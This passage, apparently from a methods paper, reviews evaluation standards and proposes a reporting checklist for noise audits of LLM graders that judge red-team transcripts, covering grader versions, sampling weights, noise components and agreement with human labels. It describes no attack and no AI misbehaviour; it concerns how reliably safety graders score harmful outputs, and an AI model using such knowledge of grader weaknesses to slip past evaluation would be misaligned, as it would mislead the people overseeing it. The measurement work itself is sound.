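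AI 800-3 also asks evaluators to disclose their statistical assumptions and recommends statistical models that separate variation between questions from variation between answers to the same question. Its examples use results from 22 language models on three question-answering benchmarks, so it offers no direct advice on LLM graders or red-teaming. NIST has a separate draft, AI 800-2, on running automated benchmarks.

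*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that draft and deals with graders directly. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union. The guide recommends checking LLM graders against human judgements on a representative sample, and keeping the graders' logs, versions and settings. Using several graders and measuring their agreement is optional. These priorities are sensible, but the guide excludes red-team testing.

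*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to name the grader's base model and describe any changes to it. It also asks them to state whether they validated the grader, whether they did so against people or another automated grader, and how well the two agreed. Readers should give less weight to agreement with another automated grader than to agreement with people.

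### A reporting list

None of these documents covers everything that readers need to interpret a noise audit of red-team graders. A full report would include:

1. The exact version, prompt and sampling settings of every grader, the dates of the runs and the number of failed calls. It should also define the pool of graders to which the result applies. In Anand's audit of published comparisons, 91.2% of papers named the grader, but far fewer gave its version.
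2. How the team sampled the transcripts, including any oversampling and the weights that correct for it.
3. Level, pattern and occasion noise as separate figures, with confidence intervals and the scale of measurement. If the team compares targets, it should add the smallest difference it could detect.
4. Agreement on the harmful transcripts, by category of harm, beside the overall agreement.
5. The correlation between graders' errors and the effective number of graders. A team without human labels should state that it doesn't know these figures.
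6. Each grader's precision and recall against human labels, for each target model, with the number of labels and the agreement between labellers. The raw success rate belongs beside any corrected one.
7. The verdicts that changed between runs, prompts or graders, with identifiers so that others can read the transcripts. The report should also state whether any conclusion changed with them, such as which target is safer or whether a model meets its release limit.
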